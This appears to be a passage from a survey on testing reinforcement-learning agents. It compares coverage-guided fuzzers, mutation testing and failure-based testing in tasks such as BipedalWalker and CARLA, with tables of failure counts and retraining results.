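When test sets of all sizes were compared together, coverage was closely related to the share of mutants killed. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was between 0.79 and 0.95. When only sets of equal size were compared, the correlation fell in every program, but by very different amounts. For Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the sets and the type of coverage. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from 0.85 to almost zero.

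Part of the remaining correlation is unavoidable, because a test can't kill a mutant in code that it never runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore also calculated the share of reached mutants that the tests killed. With test suite size held constant, this share generally had only a low correlation with coverage.

Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. Statement coverage, which counts lines, ranked the test sets almost exactly as branch coverage did, and so did a third kind that requires every combination of conditions. A finer grid or longer sequences may therefore not predict faults better just because they are harder to cover.

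Inozemtseva and Holmes treated any mutant that survived all the developers' tests as harmless, which excluded up to 35% of the mutants in a program. Some of these were probably real defects that the tests had missed.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It compares one test suite from each of a large number of open-source projects and finds that statement coverage is the best predictor of how many mutants a suite kills. The two results concern different questions. A developer can learn something from coverage about whether a project's only test suite is any good, but a researcher comparing two tools on the same program, with equally many tests from each, may learn very little from it.

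For agents, comparing equal numbers of tests may still be unfair, because failures can shorten runs. If 100 BipedalWalker runs all last 300 steps, they visit 30,000 states. If the robot instead falls at step 50 in half of the runs, they visit only 17,500. The second set finds 50 failures but may well have lower state coverage, so ranking the sets by coverage could favor the one that found no failures.

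### Where failures lie

In Lunar Lander, Mazouni fixed the terrain and varied only the two components of the initial force, so the agent's failures can be mapped directly. About 0.5% of four million evenly spaced starts failed, and these failures were concentrated in certain regions, notably one corner of the map. MDPFuzz with coverage, MDPFuzz without it, and random testing all found about the same number of failures, although this clustering should suit a search that learns from earlier tests.

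One possible reason is that MDPFuzz stores a failing test without changing it further, so one failure does not directly lead to others nearby. But the same rule applied in the six tasks where the fuzzers beat random testing, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Guiding tests towards new behaviour did not produce a wider range of failures either. In Mazouni's t-SNE maps of the failing tests, the failures found by the three methods were spread similarly in four of the seven tasks. In CARLA and the task with cooperating agents, random testing found widely scattered failures, while both fuzzers found failures mostly in particular clusters.

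Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a different assumption: agents fail mostly where the task is hard. They argue that reward is a poor guide for well-trained agents because it is nearly always high. In Cart-Pole, for example, every passing test earns exactly the same reward. Their method, Prior Random Testing, combines two ideas:

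- For each variable in the starting conditions, the tester names the value that makes the task hardest. This might be a high initial speed in Cart-Pole, or a standing start in the middle of the valley in Mountain Car.
- The method also spreads the tests out by placing each new one where the earlier ones are sparsest.

Suppose a variable runs from 0 to 1 and the existing tests are at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 from the nearest test, but the end of the range, 1, is 0.3 from its nearest test, so the next test is at 1. This procedure favours the ends of the range, so the tester adds a mapping that moves the preference to the hardest value. With several variables, the method sets one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest gap. After each choice, it considers only the earlier tests that are close to the value it has just chosen.

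A confidence setting $\lambda$ determines how close the tests are to the preferred point. Each test's distance from that point is the largest allowed distance multiplied by $u^{\lambda}$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, all distances are equally likely. With $\lambda = 3$, half the tests fall within 12.5% of the largest distance.

Lin and colleagues report that the method cut testing effort by more than half compared with random testing and produced more varied tests. They found two main patterns of failure. Some failures form blocks, which the tester's knowledge of hard tasks helps to locate. Others are isolated points, and spreading the tests evenly is a better way to find them.

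The even spread is a form of coverage, but it covers starting conditions rather than behaviour, so the method can calculate it without running the agent. The saving comes from both ideas together, so it does not show how much the even spread contributes. The saving does suggest that a hard situation is a better target than a rare one. A busy junction, for example, may be hard for a driving agent but also very common, and a search for novelty would soon stop selecting it.

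### What guidance costs

Suppose a share $r$ of tests fail and each test takes time $c$, including any time for guidance. In a fixed time $T$, the tester finds $Tr/c$ failures. Guidance therefore pays off only if

$$\frac{r_{\text{guided}}}{r_{\text{unguided}}} > \frac{c_{\text{guided}}}{c_{\text{unguided}}}.$$

In Mazouni's new implementation, using the density more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA. In the other six tasks, it would therefore have had to more than double the share of failing tests to find as many failures in the same time as testing without it.

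Kang and colleagues compared a wider range of tools and found the same trade-off. They gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on Mountain Car, BipedalWalker and CARLA, and repeated every experiment five times. They counted only failures that a second policy could avoid, and all three agents were fairly robust. They call the quality-diversity tool by Mazouni and colleagues QDFuzz.

| Method | Mountain Car: failures | BipedalWalker: tests | BipedalWalker: share failing | BipedalWalker: failures | CARLA: share failing | CARLA: failures |
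|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 | 444,764 | 1.8% | 8,026 | 6.6% | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 359,301 | 3.3% | 11,945 | 15.2% | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 131,919 | 5.6% | 7,330 | 9.0% | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1.0% | 1,050 | 7.9% | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1.1% | 1,000 | 6.3% | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 7,413 | 1.3% | 97 | 3.8% | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in all three tasks. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had a higher share of failing tests than any other method, about three times that of random testing. But it ran less than a third as many tests, so it found fewer failures in total. In CARLA, every method ran between about 1,900 and 2,400 tests, so the ranking depended largely on the share of failing tests, and QDFuzz rose to second place.

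In BipedalWalker and CARLA, SeqDivFuzz, which stops runs that look too similar to earlier ones, was slow, and each of its tests was less likely to find a failure than a random test. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because SeqDivFuzz relies on state coverage, which they consider only weakly related to crashes. As evidence they cite the replication of MDPFuzz and the study by Trujillo and colleagues, though the Trujillo study did not measure crashes.

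CureFuzz's result in BipedalWalker probably depends more on how it manages its seeds than on its curiosity score. It began with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 failures in every repetition. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so quickly that they run out early. CureFuzz may therefore have found one failure per seed and then stopped.

The win for MDPFuzz doesn't necessarily contradict the replication, because the two studies made different comparisons. Mazouni compared MDPFuzz with a version of the tool without its density. Kang and colleagues compared it with other tools and included no version without coverage, so their experiment can't show what the density contributes.

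It is unclear whether the MDPFuzz that Kang and colleagues tested used the density. They write that they chose an updated version because the replication had found simpler methods more effective, and they describe its guidance as lightweight and based on sensitivity. Their running times also suggest that it did not use the density. In BipedalWalker, their MDPFuzz needed only about 24% more time per test than random testing, far less than the extra time that Mazouni measured for the density. If the density was switched off, the winner was in effect the fuzzer without coverage, and the two studies agree.

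### Number and variety of failures

The number of failures depends partly on how Kang and colleagues counted them. They treated two failures as distinct if either the initial seed or the trajectory differed, so a thousand nearly identical falls could count as a thousand failures.

The ranking changed when Kang and colleagues grouped similar trajectories. MDPFuzz's 291 failures in CARLA formed only 2.0 clusters on average, the lowest possible number. SeqDivFuzz's 77 failures formed 8.4, and the failures from random testing formed 6.2. They conclude that SeqDivFuzz is better at finding diverse failures.

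Their significance tests give this claim limited support. The six methods did not differ significantly in the variety of their inputs. In the variety of their trajectories, random testing, G-Model and QDFuzz formed the stronger group, and SeqDivFuzz, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz formed the weaker one. The clearer result is that the methods rarely found failures from the same seeds, which is a good reason to use more than one.

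### What retraining on the failures achieved

If varied failures are more valuable, an agent should learn more from them. Kang and colleagues tested this in BipedalWalker by retraining the agent on each method's failures and then running all six methods again. Every training set contained 10,000 steps from failing runs and 90,000 from normal ones, so finding more failures gave a method no advantage.

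The table shows how the number of failures changed when the researchers tested the retrained agent with the same method, with random testing and with MDPFuzz.

| Failures used for retraining | Same method | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −8% | −8% | −24% |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | +31% |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | +15% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | +26% |
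| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% |

Repairing the agent with the failures QDFuzz found produced the largest improvement when the agent was tested with QDFuzz again, but random testing and MDPFuzz both found more failures than before. The agent had apparently learned to handle the kind of test that QDFuzz produces and become worse at others. Anyone who checks a repair only with the tool that found the failures would miss the decline on other tests.

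Retraining led to improvements against all six testing methods only when it used the failures found by SeqDivFuzz. These improvements ranged from 2% to 80%. Retraining on the failures from random testing or MDPFuzz helped against every method except SeqDivFuzz, which found 85 failures before retraining and about 100 afterwards. This difference of 13 to 20 failures is only weak evidence that variety has a general advantage.

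In an earlier experiment, Pang and colleagues took failures found by MDPFuzz, labelled the right actions by hand, and retrained the ACAS Xu networks on them. MDPFuzz then found 29 failures in 12 hours, down from 139, while the average reward on 3,000 ordinary tests stayed almost the same. This shows that the failures were useful for repair, but not that coverage guidance was needed to find them. The researchers also used only MDPFuzz to count failures after retraining.

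### Planted defects as a measure of test quality

The number of failures found in one agent depends on that agent's particular weaknesses. Ideally, a tester would know the share of all real faults that a test set detects, but Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* that the full set of faults is usually unknowable. Mutation testing instead uses defects that the tester has planted and can therefore count.

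The planted defects should resemble mistakes that developers really make. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) derives its mutations from a taxonomy of real faults in reinforcement-learning programs, collected from software repositories. A mutation of this kind typically affects training, so the tester has to train a new agent to see its effect.

A conventional program usually gives the same answer every time, but two agents trained with the same correct code can behave differently, which makes it harder to decide when a test set has killed a mutant. Suppose ten healthy agents fail 2% of the tests on average and ten agents trained with a planted defect fail 6%. A rule that requires a difference of ten percentage points would let the mutant survive, whereas a statistical comparison of the two groups might count it as killed. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based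 on Real Faults* (2023) compared several definitions of a killed mutant and found that the choice affects which mutants count as killed, so a mutation score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

Mutation testing can also evaluate tests of the training code. *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2024) presents a reusable test suite for common learning algorithms and the tasks developers build around them. The suite killed 90% of the mutants for three quarters of the agents. Generic tests, which need no extra work from the programmer, killed almost half of all mutants. These tests can find an error in how a program updates its estimates, but they are not meant to find a traffic situation in which a correctly trained car crashes.

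Researchers could repeat Inozemtseva and Holmes's experiment on agents by planting defects in them. They would draw many test sets of equal size, measure the state coverage of each on a healthy agent, and count how many damaged agents each set detects. Coverage would be less closely related to detection than in a conventional program, where a mutated line stays in the same place, because a damaged agent acts differently and the same starting conditions can lead it through states that the healthy agent never visited.

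### What a count of failures leaves out

Defenders of coverage can accept most of this evidence and still object to judging coverage by the number of failures found. Unlike a failure count, coverage shows what the tests never tried. Suppose two testers each run 5,000 tests of a driving agent and neither finds a failure. By failure count, their test sets are equally good. But if one tester drove in all weathers and the other only on dry roads, the second has learned nothing about how the agent handles rain.

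This objection matters most for well-trained agents, because they rarely fail. If all 5,000 tests were drawn at random from the same range of conditions, the second tester can be 95% confident that the agent fails in less than 0.06% of such conditions. That figure applies only to dry roads, and running more tests on dry roads would not extend it to other roads.

Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend coverage for finding poorly tested parts of a program but advise against using it as a target. Their recommendation depends only on a weak form of the first premise, that the items correspond to differences a tester cares about, and not on the other three. If the second tester adds tests in the rain and the agent passes them all, the tester has still found no failures but has learned how the agent behaves on wet roads.
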